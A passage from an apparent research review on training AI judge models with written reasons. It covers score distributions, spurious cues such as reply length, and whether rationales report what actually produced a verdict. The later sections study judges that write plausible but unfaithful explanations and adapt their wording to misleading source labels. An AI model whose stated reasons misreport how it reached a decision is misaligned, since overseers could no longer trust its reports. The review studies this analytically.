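The other half of the gain required real explanations, so regularisation and content may contribute about equally for this judge and this quality. The researchers tested random words only on naturalness. The shares could well differ for comprehensiveness, where a useful explanation has to identify what a reply left out.

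Shah and colleagues also examined what the judges would predict if the computation stopped at an earlier layer. Between layers 26 and 31 of 32, the judges trained with explanations were less certain about the next token than those trained on scores alone. At the last layer, they were slightly more certain in 16 of 18 cases. Shah and colleagues interpret this as more thorough deliberation before a decision. The result is nearly the opposite of what Wadhwa and colleagues found in GPT-2, where answer-first training made the correct answer emerge earlier.

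The result could also be an artefact of the measure, which covers every word in the vocabulary, not just the possible scores. If the network holds information about the coming explanation when it is about to give the score, an early reading will spread probability over words from that explanation. The judge would then look undecided even if it had already settled on a score. Measuring uncertainty among the possible scores alone would show whether it really decides later.

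### How writing reasons first can narrow the scores

Asking a judge for its reasons first doesn't always help either. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) prompted GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to judge pairs of replies, with or without a brief explanation before the judgment. The pairs came from RewardBench and MT-Bench, where people had marked the better reply.

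The result depends on how one reads the score. A judge assigns a probability to every possible score, but software usually records only the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives one reply a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 4 for both, so they tie, but the average scores are 4.4 and 2.8. *TrustJudge* identifies this loss of information as a main cause of contradictions between a judge's scores and its direct comparisons. Wang and colleagues found that the average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that using the whole distribution usually works better.

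These are the accuracies on RewardBench in per cent, using the average. In the first task, the judge scores each reply separately from 1 to 9, and the reply with the higher score wins. In the second, it reads both replies and chooses one:

| Judge | Scoring, reasons first | Scoring, no reasons | Choosing, reasons first | Choosing, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
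| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

All four judges scored replies more accurately without reasons, by 6.5 points on average. When each judge's most likely score was used instead of its average score, leaving out reasons improved accuracy by only 1.4 points. This suggests that much of the harm from reasons comes from narrowing the spread of the scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores was 0.103 without reasons and 0.039 with them. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.101 without reasons and 0.060 with them.

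A standard formula for variance shows how one written reason can remove part of the spread:

Var(score) = average of Var(score | reason) + Var(average score | reason)

The first term is the uncertainty that remains once the judge has written a particular reason, and the second is the variation between reasons. Suppose the safety judge writes the chlorine sentence 70% of the time and then gives the cleaning advice an average score of 2 out of 9. The other 30% of the time, it writes that vinegar is a food and gives an average score of 7. Its overall average is 3.5, and the second term is 0.7 × 0.3 × 5² = 5.25. A judge that writes a single explanation will have an average of either 2 or 7, with no sign that it could easily have been the other. Writing several explanations and averaging the scores would account for this variation, but would take several times as much computation.

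When choosing between two replies, however, the three smaller judges did better with reasons first, while GPT-4o did better with reasons on MT-Bench but without them on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two replies in one step is harder for a judge, so weaker judges gain more from reasoning than they lose from the reduced spread. On MT-Bench, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without reasons, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Its developers had trained it to write feedback before a verdict, so prompting it for an immediate verdict takes it far from its training.

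The smaller judges could also avoid the problem by scoring both replies in one prompt instead of naming a winner. In this format, Llama-3.1-8B reached 76.8% on RewardBench without reasons, compared with 74.2% when it explained and then chose. The first score may serve as an intermediate step for the second, while adding very few tokens.

These comparisons change only the prompt, so they don't test training on reasons. The explanations were brief, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. For a current model that reasons at length before scoring, the benefit of the reasoning could outweigh a narrower spread of scores.

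### Training a judge that reasons before it scores

Chiang and colleagues tried to combine written reasons with scores read from the whole distribution. They start from a weakness of the cross-entropy loss, which doesn't depend on how far the wrong scores are from the correct one. Suppose the correct score is 1, and a judge gives it a probability of 0.5. The loss is 0.69 whether the other half of the probability is on 2 or on 5. An earlier method, RAFT, instead trains on the squared error of the average score. The average is 1.5 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the losses are 0.25 and 4.

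TRACT adds such a squared error to the ordinary loss on the reasons and the score:

L = w · ( Σ y · p(y | x, r) − y* )² − log p(r, y* | x)

Here x is the prompt with the reply to be graded, r is the reasoning, y* is the correct score, and the sum runs over the possible scores from 1 to 5. Chiang and colleagues call the coefficient w λ, but it multiplies the score loss, so it is closer to 1/λ in this report's notation. They tried values of w from 0.2 to 10, which correspond very roughly to our λ between 5 and 0.1. Setting w to 1 worked well, and most of the other values still beat ordinary reason-first training.

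Their training set has about 100,000 examples, with scores and reasons from GPT-4. The table shows how closely the scores of judges based on Mistral-7B correlated with the reference scores, averaged over four test sets. A correlation of 1 would be perfect:

| Text before the score | Loss on the score | How the score is read | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-entropy | Most likely | 0.488 |
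| Reasons, learned from GPT-4 | Cross-entropy | Most likely | 0.557 |
| None | Squared error | Average | 0.623 |
| Reasons, learned from GPT-4 | Both | Average | 0.556 |
| Reasons, learned from a similar judge (TRACT) | Both | Average | 0.650 |

With the ordinary loss, writing reasons first raised the correlation by 0.069. Switching to squared error and averages raised it by 0.135 without any reasons. After that switch, adding reasons learned from GPT-4 lowered the correlation by 0.067, and only the full TRACT method did better with reasons than without, by 0.027. About two thirds of that gain came from MT-Bench, which has 320 replies. For most purposes, a judge that gives only a score might be the better choice, since it produces almost the same correlation without writing reasons.

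GPT-4's reasons did harm because the judge trained on them but had to rely on its own reasons when it was used. After this training, the judge's predictions on the training examples were typically off by 0.12 points when it read GPT-4's reasons and by 0.63 when it read its own. GPT-4 had also supplied the scores, and well-written reasons often reveal the score that follows. A judge can therefore learn to infer the score from the reasons without learning to write reasons that lead to the right score.

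TRACT reduces this mismatch in two stages. The researchers first train a judge on GPT-4's reasons and have it write its own reasons for every training example. They then replace the scores it predicts with the correct ones and train a fresh copy of the original model on the result. Some of the reasons now point to the wrong score, so the new judge cannot rely on them completely. Its typical error was 0.45 whether it used the training reasons or its own. Using a fresh copy was important, because continuing to train the first judge gave a correlation of only 0.515.

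A score-first judge cannot have this mismatch, because it scores before it writes any reasons. Its scores also depend less on the quality of what it writes. When Chiang and colleagues followed ordinary training with a second stage that used only the squared error on the score, the judge's reasoning deteriorated. The judge sometimes wrote at great length and often left out the phrase that introduces the score. A score-first judge with a very small λ might write equally poor explanations, but only after it had given its scores.

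Their experiments don't include a judge trained to give its score before a reason. Such a judge, trained with squared error on the score and a modest loss on the reason, would be a natural comparison with the judge that reached 0.623. Shah and colleagues' results suggest that it could improve on that figure without needing extra computation in use.

### When the label doesn't say enough

A judge trained on labels alone can need many of them before its accuracy changes much. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four judges on preference labels from 17 sources. With 256 labels from each source, accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +1.9 points. With all the training data, it rose by 1.6 to 9.2 points. They suggest that a label shows which reply should win, but not which qualities should count for more.

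To get more from the 256 labels, they had each judge compare the replies separately on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. They then learned how much weight to give each quality, leaving the judge itself unchanged. This raised accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 points for the same four judges. The method takes a lot of computation, because asking about 87 qualities with the replies in both orders requires 174 calls for every pair. But the gain suggests that information about what matters in a reply can make up for a shortage of labels.

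It also suggests that a good reason for a preference should explain why the winner's advantages matter more in that case than the loser's. Judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of individual qualities. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, yet all of them found the second plan more specific. A judge on either side could say that the second plan is more specific, so saying it doesn't explain why a judge preferred that plan. Training on a reason that lacks this explanation may teach a judge to recognise a quality it already recognises.

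*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge at Netflix whose reasons guide revisions. Another model writes short messages telling viewers why they might like a film or series. The judge checks each message against three requirements and outputs a pass or fail label, followed by a reason. If a message fails, the writing model can make up to three new attempts. It receives the reason as an instruction for the next draft, so a correct "fail" with the wrong reason would lead it to fix the wrong thing.

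The developers tune the judge's written rubric and leave its weights unchanged. In each round, the judge labels messages that people have already labelled, with written reasons for the failures. When the judge and the person both fail a message, a second model checks whether their reasons agree. A third model then revises the rubric to fix the wrong labels and mismatched reasons. The check appears reliable, since it matched trained raters' verdicts on 98.6% of 300 pairs of reasons.

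Kong and colleagues tested whether the reasons helped by comparing this method with revising the rubric from wrong labels alone. They repeated both methods with eight random divisions of the data, which contained roughly 900 human-labelled messages at the start of the online experiments. For one requirement, using reasons made the judge reject more bad messages, but also more good ones. For another, the original rubric was already so good that neither method made much difference. For the third, revising from labels alone made the judge worse in every round, so the procedure reverted to essentially the original rubric. Using reasons made the judge better on bad messages and slightly better on good ones.

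Human reasons can therefore improve a judge's labels even when the judge writes its own reason afterwards. But they do so through the rubric, which the judge reads before it gives the label, so the improvement isn't evidence that a training loss on reasons would help. The model that revises the rubric also gets extra examples when the reasons disagree. Giving that model the same number of extra failed messages, chosen at random and without the human reasons, would show how much the reasons themselves contributed.

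## Whether training on reasons stops a model relying on misleading cues

A judge can match every label in its training data for the wrong reason. Suppose a developer trains the safety judge on 1,000 replies, and every unsafe reply is long while every safe one is short. Length and harm predict the labels equally well, so a judge that goes by length alone reaches zero training loss, and more examples of the same kind would not reveal the problem. On new replies whose length has nothing to do with harm, it would get 50% right. If the unsafe replies were short and the safe ones long, it would get 0%.

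Real preference data contains misleading cues. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that surface features such as verbosity had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with people's choices.

Training on written reasons could teach the judge to use chemistry rather than reply length, because it cannot predict the sentence about chlorine gas from length. But the judge could also fit all the training data by taking the verdict from length and the reason from chemistry. Only a test in which length does not predict the correct verdict can show which rule the judge has learned.

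### Agents that followed the feature they had to explain

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train agents that moved around a simulated room. The room held four objects, and an agent earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. In one experiment, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could use any of the three. At test time, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use.

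Some agents also had to predict explanations that mentioned only one feature. An agent trained on texture, for example, described the texture of each object it approached, then explained the result of its choice in words such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The table shows how often agents went by each feature at test time, averaged over three training runs:

| Feature | Agents without explanations (%) | Agents trained to explain this feature (%) |
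|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4 | 95.5 |
| Shape | 24.2 | 87.5 |
| Texture | 15.4 | 86.2 |

The rewards did not favour any feature, so the explanations must have made the difference. The explanations worked for whichever feature they mentioned, which is a risk as well as a benefit. If a teacher model had explained the judge's labels by saying the unsafe replies were too long, the judge would presumably have relied on length even more. The rationales that Just and colleagues used in preference learning often criticised length.

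The agents predicted descriptions before the choice and explanations of the result after it. They never received either as input, so the text could affect their choices only through training, as in answer-first training. Lampinen and colleagues weighted the explanation loss by 0.033 to make it about as large as the main losses early in training. They didn't test descriptions and explanations separately in this experiment, but they did in a harder task where agents had to find out by trial which feature mattered. In that task, only explanations produced any learning on their own.

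Agents did no better with uninformative explanations, drawn at random from those possible in any room, than with none. Extra training targets weren't enough either. In the two-dimensional rooms, all agents in the main comparison learned to reconstruct the whole image they saw, but agents with explanations solved 91.3% of the ordinary odd-one-out tasks, while those without solved 61.9%.

These results are evidence against regularisation as the cause, though the researchers ran the controls on different tasks from the one with three matching features. The agents without explanations also struggled to learn the tasks at all, so there was little overfitting for random text to prevent. A pretrained language model is very different from these agents, and the reasons it is trained on rarely come from a program that always names the right feature.

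### Planted cues, with the explanation first

In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, selected so that a cue matched the label perfectly. The four main cues were text length, a present-tense verb, a plural noun, and membership of a cluster of similar texts. The 500 test examples came from the original data, where the cues had little connection with the labels.

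The explanation came before the answer, both in training and in use. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the average gain in points:

| Dataset | No cue, labels only | No cue, explanations | Length cue, labels only | Length cue, explanations | Average gain over four cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE (which sentence makes sense) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.4 | 89.4 | −0.2 |
| CREAK (true or false claims) | 84.2 | 85.0 | 60.4 | 80.2 | 10.0 |
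| e-SNLI (entailment) | 91.6 | 89.2 | 69.8 | 76.2 | 13.0 |
| SBIC (offensive posts) | 79.0 | 75.0 | 50.4 | 53.4 | 2.5 |

Explanations restored most of the lost accuracy on CREAK. On ComVE, the cues had barely lowered accuracy, so there was little to restore. SBIC is closest to the example of the safety judge, since every offensive post in the training set was long and every inoffensive one short. Explanations barely helped on SBIC, where the correlation between the model's answers and the length of the post fell only from 0.77 to 0.67.

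Ludan and colleagues removed the link between cue and label at test time but did not reverse it. Their figures still allow a rough estimate of accuracy under a reversed cue. If the cue, the labels and the model's answers are all evenly split, and the cue is unrelated to the labels, then:

accuracy with cue reversed ≈ test accuracy − ½ × correlation between answers and cue

For a judge that goes only by length, this correctly gives 50% − 50% = 0%. For the length cue on CREAK, the correlation was 0.847 with labels only and 0.325 with explanations, so the estimates are about 18% and 64%. These differ by much more than the test accuracies do.

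The benefit depended on how closely the cue matched the label. On e-SNLI with the cluster cue, label-only training was better when the correlation between cue and label was 0.6 (85.8% compared with 82.8%). Training with explanations was better at 0.8 (87.0% compared with 84.2%) and far better at 1.0 (79.8% compared with 61.4%). Few real cues match the label perfectly, so a developer should expect smaller gains than the main results suggest, and perhaps a small loss.

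Explanations sometimes lowered accuracy even with a perfect cue. When every offensive post contained a username marked with "@", accuracy was 42.6% with labels only and 38.3% with explanations. Ludan and colleagues suggest that a one-character cue is especially easy to pick up.

Small models did worse. On e-SNLI without a planted cue, training on explanations lowered T5-base's accuracy from 86.6% to 55.6% and BART-base's from 85.6% to 46.2%. With planted cues, the models' answers usually became less correlated with the cue, but this would also happen if the models had started to guess. On the offensive posts, the correlation between BART-base's answers and length rose from 0.29 to 0.71.

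A control with irrelevant explanations gave a different result from the control with agents. Ludan and colleagues gave each example an explanation written for another example with the same label. Over two datasets and three cues, this raised GPT-3's accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 10.3 for the correct explanations. So most of the gain depended on the explanation fitting the example, but more than a quarter did not. In Shah and colleagues' test, random words taken from explanations with the same score produced about half of the gain.

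None of these figures shows what training alone achieved, because GPT-3 could read its own explanation before it answered.

### Natural cues, with the answer first

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, put the rationale after the label, so theirs is the most direct test of answer-first training. They used six models with 140 to 774 million parameters and tested cues already in the datasets. In SNLI, they counted 3,496 features, nearly all of them single words, that were significantly correlated with a label. They then picked out 333 hard test pairs in which such features pointed only to wrong answers, a natural version of the reversed cue.

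The table shows accuracy on the hard pairs with labels only, and the change in points when the models also trained on rationales. The figures are averages over five runs, and "none clear" means that the change was within one standard error of zero:

| Model | 1,000 examples, labels only (%) | Change | 50,000 examples, labels only (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 56.9 | +1.4 | 76.9 | −2.3 |
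| T5-base | 67.4 | none clear | 81.1 | −2.6 |
| GPT2-medium | 47.6 | +3.6 | 73.2 | −1.4 |
| BART-large | 73.8 | +2.0 | 86.4 | none clear |
| T5-large | 75.4 | none clear | 85.1 | none clear |
| GPT2-large | 50.5 | +3.6 | 76.9 | −2.0 |

Rationales helped four of the models a little when there were few training examples, but with many examples they harmed four and clearly helped none. The largest loss came with 10,000 examples, when BART-base's score fell by 4.5 points on the hard pairs, compared with 0.9 on the whole test set. Training on rationales apparently made it rely more on the cues. Larger models within a family mostly did better, and BART-large showed no clear harm on the hard pairs at any training set size.

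More data had the opposite effect in one of Ludan and colleagues' tests. With a present-tense cue planted in the offensive posts, going from 1,000 to 4,000 examples lowered label-only accuracy from 78.6% to 65.4%, while accuracy with explanations stayed at about 77%. They also changed the learning rate and the number of passes, so the comparison is not exact. A plausible reason for the difference is that a perfect planted cue has no exceptions, however large the sample, whereas a larger sample of natural data includes more exceptions to each cue, so the model can learn from the labels not to rely on it.

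On CommonsenseQA, most changes on hard questions were no larger than the standard error. Ross and colleagues found only 43 cues in that dataset, so models trained on it may have had fewer shortcuts to unlearn.

Their baseline was fair because they tuned the learning rate separately for models with and without rationales. They also added a label-only copy of every example to the rationale training set, because this worked better than rationale examples alone. If the software averaged the loss over all target tokens, these copies roughly halved the effective λ, which may be why the copies helped. They didn't test other weights, and a smaller λ might have avoided some of the harm in the larger training sets.

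Shuffling the rationales between examples removed the benefit. With 1,000 examples, BART-large gained 2.0 points on the hard pairs from the correct rationales and lost 2.5 from shuffled ones. BART-base gained 1.4 and lost 4.4. The gains on these pairs therefore don't come from just any extra text acting as a regulariser. Ludan and colleagues matched their shuffled rationales by label, but Ross and colleagues did not say that they did. A rationale that argues for a different label may do more damage than an irrelevant one.

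The kind of reason mattered too. On the hard CommonsenseQA questions, BART-large gained 2.2 points when trained on explanations of why the correct option was right, but lost 3.7 points when trained on explanations of why the other options were wrong. The explanations of wrong options were about twice as long, but the model still lost 1.7 points when they were cut to the same maximum length as the others.

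Both studies trained T5-base and BART-base on 1,000 examples with e-SNLI explanations and no planted cue. Accuracy on the ordinary test set fell by 31 and 39 points in the reason-first study but hardly changed in the answer-first one. The studies also differed in the number of labels, the length of training and the version of T5, so the order of reason and answer may not be the whole cause. Still, the difference fits the earlier finding that weak student models often write bad reasons and then follow them.

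### Tests on judge models

*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) studies a case similar to that of the safety judge. It planted a format or verbosity bias in preference data, then tested judges on ordinary data and on data with the opposite bias. It reports that rationales made its judge less susceptible to the planted bias. However, the judge without rationales was not trained on them and did not write them when tested, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training on rationales from any effect of writing them.

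Research on newer judges mostly changes the prompt or the training pairs. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare two summaries, with true, false or uninformative labels for their sources in the prompt. The basic prompt had the judge choose a summary and then explain its choice. Another prompt had it first write notes with quotations for each criterion, then base its scores on those notes without editing them. Its judgements were much less sensitive to the labels with this prompt. However, the prompt also added a fixed set of criteria and several extra steps, so writing reasons before the verdict is only one possible cause of the improvement.

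Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested judges for 12 biases, including length, and found significant biases in current models. They then added rejected replies with the misleading feature to the training data, so that the feature no longer predicted the label. This reduced bias and largely preserved the judges' general accuracy. A developer who knows that length is misleading can do the same by adding long safe replies and short unsafe ones. Reasons would be more useful for cues that nobody has noticed, because a person can write a reason without knowing which cue is misleading.

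None of these experiments isolates the effect of putting the answer first. An experiment that did so would train three copies of a current judge on the same replies with the planted length cue: one on labels only, one on labels followed by reasons, and one on reasons followed by labels. Each copy would then judge short unsafe replies and long safe ones, and only its first verdict would count. Shah and colleagues' judges improved on new datasets, but those gains can't replace this test, because a new dataset can contain the same cue.

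The same test could detect the hybrid rule. If the answer-first judge calls a short reply about bleach and vinegar "safe", the experimenter can replace that verdict with "unsafe" and let the judge write its reason. If it then writes the sentence about chlorine gas, it has learned the chemistry but does not use it to reach its verdict.

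## Whether the written reasons report what produced the answer

A judge that has learned the hybrid rule bases its verdict on length but its written reason on chemistry. Its reasons are therefore plausible but not faithful. Readers may well accept them anyway, so readers' approval is not evidence that reasons are faithful.

Whether training on reasons improves the answers is a separate question, and all four combinations are possible:

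| | The reason is faithful | The reason is not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the text improves answers | The judge learns chemistry from the reasons and uses it for both the verdict and the reason | Shuffled words after the answer raise accuracy but explain nothing |
| Training on the text does not improve answers | The judge goes by the word "bleach" and writes "It mentions bleach" | The judge learns to write about chlorine but still takes its verdict from length |

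Wadhwa and colleagues' student models became more accurate after training on shuffled rationales, as did Shah and colleagues' judge models after training on random words. So a gain in accuracy after training on reasons doesn't show that the reasons a model writes are faithful to what produced its answer.

### The argument from order

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, chose reason-first training partly because of this problem. They argue that a rationale written after the answer, or learned as a separate task, by design cannot affect the decision, so nothing guarantees that it is faithful. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) likewise finds no strong reason to expect reasoning to be faithful if it leaves the answer unchanged.

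But a report can be accurate without influencing what it reports, just as a flight recorder records a flight without affecting it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also acknowledges this, adding that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful. A reason written after the answer could be faithful if it drew on the same internal features as the answer. This is possible in a transformer because attention gives the judge access to the states that produced "unsafe" while it writes the reason.

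However, the rationale loss doesn't reward the judge for using those states, and it can penalise a faithful reason. Suppose a half-trained judge answers "unsafe" because the input contains the word "bleach". The faithful reason would be "It mentions bleach", but the reason in the training text is about chlorine gas, so making the faithful reason less likely lowers the loss. The reason the judge learns to write will be faithful only if training also changes how it reaches its verdict.

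### Testing whether answers and reasons fail together

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) reports an early test of whether answers and reasons share internal features. The test used T5 models with 220 million parameters, trained to write an answer and then an explanation. The training data were e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E, which adds human explanations to CommonsenseQA.

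They first examined a design that forces the answer to depend on the reason. One network writes a reason from the question, and a second network chooses an answer from the reason without seeing the question. On the version of CoS-E with three options per question, the second network chose correctly 53.5% of the time. It reached 62.0% with the answer-first model's reasons and 84.8% with human reasons. Forcing the dependence therefore greatly reduced accuracy, partly because many human explanations make little sense without the question.

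The first test of the answer-first models added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If some level of noise ruined the explanation but not the answer, or the reverse, the two could not be closely connected. On the three-option questions, both held up until the noise reached a variance of 15, and both broke down at about 20. One question asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. The model answered "have fun" with a sensible explanation up to 15, but at 20 neither its answer nor its explanation was valid.

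The second test used gradients to rank the input words by how much they mattered for the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues masked the top 10%, 20% or 30%, retrained the model, and measured the quality of its explanations. Quality fell more than when they masked random words. Masking the words that mattered most for the explanation also lowered answer accuracy more than random masking did.

These results fit the idea of shared features, but Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the tests as necessary, not sufficient. A judge that bases its verdict on the word "bleach" and its reason on chemistry would probably pass both tests, because the word matters for both outputs and noise that hides it would spoil them both. Strong noise will also ruin almost anything a network writes, whether or not the outputs have a common cause.

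The models' explanations were also poor guides to the correct answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a reader model on questions with human explanations, and compared it with one given only the questions. On the three-option questions, human explanations raised the reader's accuracy by 21.3 points, while the answer-first model's explanations lowered it by 6.2. The reader had learned to rely on explanations, and the answer-first model presumably gave reasons for its wrong answers too.

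### Judges that respond to labels

A more direct test is to add an irrelevant cue and see whether it changes the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues ran this test on five judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of their tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one rated 94 of them as ties and the other 92. But the labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program that extracts sentences.

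With the ordinary verdict-first prompt and no labels, Mistral-7B preferred the first summary in 550 pairs and the second in 450. With labels added that attributed the first summary to a language model, it preferred the first in all 1,000. The labels must have determined at least 450 of those verdicts, regardless of the merits cited in the explanations that followed.

In another test, each judge gave a verdict with the labels swapped, then learned the true labels and judged again. The table shows how often the verdict changed, in per cent:

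| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that names criteria | Notes with quotations first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 80 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 76 | 76 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 82 | 18 |
| Zephyr-7B | 82 | 80 | 15 |

Naming criteria such as accuracy and fluency in the prompt made almost no difference. In the printed version of that prompt, the verdict still comes before the explanation. Tapwal and colleagues propose the last prompt as the remedy.

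The percentages count every change of verdict, including changes away from the summary that the true label favours, and Mistral apparently made only changes of that kind. According to the appendix, it chose the first summary in all 1,000 pairs with the labels swapped, and the true labels favour that summary too. If the pairs were the same, each of its revisions after the reveal moved away from the favoured summary. Mistral seems to have been reversing its verdict when corrected rather than following the label. However, the paper's results for swapped labels are not fully consistent, so the explanation remains uncertain.

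Ties also partly explain the remedy's low rates. Even without labels, judges using it declared a tie in 82% to 94% of pairs, while judges with the ordinary prompt never did. A tie was mostly the correct verdict here, since the summaries were nearly equal. But a judge that almost always declares a tie has few verdicts to change, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the remedy would work when one summary is clearly better.

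Tapwal and colleagues also compared explanations in cases where the labels left the verdict unchanged. If the labels had played no part, a faithful explanation should have stayed much the same. They report an average change of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible:

change = (1 − cosine similarity of the two explanations) / 2

A value of 0.78 would require a cosine similarity of −0.56, which would be strange for two short texts about the same pair of summaries. In the paper's tests with padded or overconfident summaries, the same measure gave 0.08 to 0.28. The higher figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines. Either way, the measure counts harmless rewording as well as changes of substance.

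Another, more informative measure is whether the wording of an explanation favours the label. When the verdict was unchanged, the wording favoured the label in about 43% of Mistral's explanations, 25% to 35% of Llama's, and 10% or less for the other three judges. So at least two of the judges adapted their explanations to a label that had not changed their verdict.

### Reasons from a writer who knows the answer

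Judge models learn this habit of defending a given verdict from their training data. Most training sets for answer-first models consist of label-conditioned rationales, in which the writer was given the verdict and then defended it.

The writers of these rationales often do the job badly. Wang and colleagues examined 100 rationales from GPT-3 and found that 42% added nothing to the question and 37% failed to justify the answer. Their remedy, contrastive decoding, picks words that become more likely because of the answer. For each candidate word t, the writer compares its probability given the correct answer a with its probability given a wrong or empty answer a′:

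score(t) = log p(t | question, a) + log [ p(t | question, a) / p(t | question, a′) ]

Human raters judged that 63% of the contrastive rationales supported the answer, compared with 48% of the ordinary ones, although the raters agreed with each other only moderately. One question was whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. The rationale from ordinary decoding was that the back is not a fruit. The rationale from contrastive decoding was that the spine supports the body, so a person with back pain could not pick strawberries.

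Contrastive decoding makes the text more specific to the label, but a rationale loss needs text that depends on the input even when the label is known. If the label is wrong, contrastive decoding should also produce a more persuasive false reason.

Wang and colleagues deliberately had the teacher justify wrong answers, then trained the student to give the wrong answer whenever it was given such a justification. A keyword marked these examples. This training made the student's answers follow its reasons more closely. The method suits only reason-first models, because an answer-first model trained on justifications of wrong answers would just get better at defending either verdict.

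Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a visible answer shapes the reasoning. Here the answer is a chatbot's full reply, and the writer has to produce the reasoning that could have led to it. Their first measure is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. The second, trajectory anchoring, is the average drop in the writer's uncertainty about the next token when it can see the answer:

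trajectory anchoring = average over tokens of [ H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far) ]

If a writer without the answer would be split evenly between two words, and with the answer is certain of one, the drop at that token is one bit. The third measure is how much easier the answer is to predict after reading the reasoning. The table gives scores for four ways of instructing Qwen3-4B, rescaled against reference texts, with lower scores meaning less dependence on the answer:

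| Instruction to the writer | Shared words | Trajectory anchoring | Answer predictable from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract plan first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the writer to hide the answer removed a few telltale words but increased the answer's influence on each token. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who keep thinking of a white bear when they try not to. A simpler explanation is that the writer must know which words to avoid, which would itself make its choices depend on the answer. Having the writer expand a plan into full reasoning worked better. The plan lists steps such as "calculate the ratio" without giving the values.

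Peng and colleagues then trained students to reason before answering, using 100,000 texts written by a 235-billion-parameter model. Before this training, Qwen3-8B solved 70.0% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics competition. It solved 33.3% after training on reasoning written with plain instructions, 40.0% after training on the version with plans, and 44.2% when the plans came from a specially trained writer. The researchers attribute the drops to the mismatch between a writer that knew the answer and a student that doesn't.

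Some of the loss probably occurred because the training questions contained little mathematics of that difficulty. A control group trained on reasoning written without the answer would have helped separate the causes, but Peng and colleagues ran that comparison only on ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests. There, the control group scored 45.2, and students trained on plainly instructed label-conditioned reasoning scored slightly lower, at 44.0.

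An answer-first student largely avoids the mismatch because, like the writer, it already has an answer when it writes its reason. Label-conditioned rationales therefore suit answer-first training better than reason-first training. The drawback is that the student learns to imitate a writer who never questions the answer.

### When the label is wrong

Suppose an annotator mistakenly marks the bleach advice as safe. The writer, told that the label is "safe", explains that bleach and vinegar are common household products, which is true. The student then trains on the wrong verdict, as it would with labels alone, and also on an explanation that links household products with safety.

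The feature account predicts that this makes things worse, because the student may learn to represent how common a product is and treat that as evidence that it is safe. The regularisation account predicts the opposite, because a model that memorises fewer individual labels might also learn fewer of the annotator's mistakes.

Peng and colleagues didn't test wrong labels, and their student models reasoned before answering. A suitable experiment would reverse 10% of the labels and have a writer justify every label, including the wrong ones. It would then train one judge on the labels alone and another on the labels with rationales, and test both on correctly labelled examples. Repeating the experiment with the rationales shuffled among examples would show whether any protection against the wrong labels came from the rationales' content.

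A developer can also have the writer judge each example without seeing the label, and keep only the examples where its judgement matches the label. Zhu and colleagues filtered their reason-first training data this way. Suppose 50 of 1,000 safety labels are wrong, and the writer is right 90% of the time, independently of the annotators. It will agree with 855 of the 950 correct labels and 5 of the 50 wrong ones, so the share of wrong labels falls from 5% to 0.6%. In practice, the writer and the annotators will tend to misjudge the same difficult cases, so the improvement would be smaller. The filter also discards 95 correct examples, probably including many of the most instructive ones.

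### Reasons written first can also come too late

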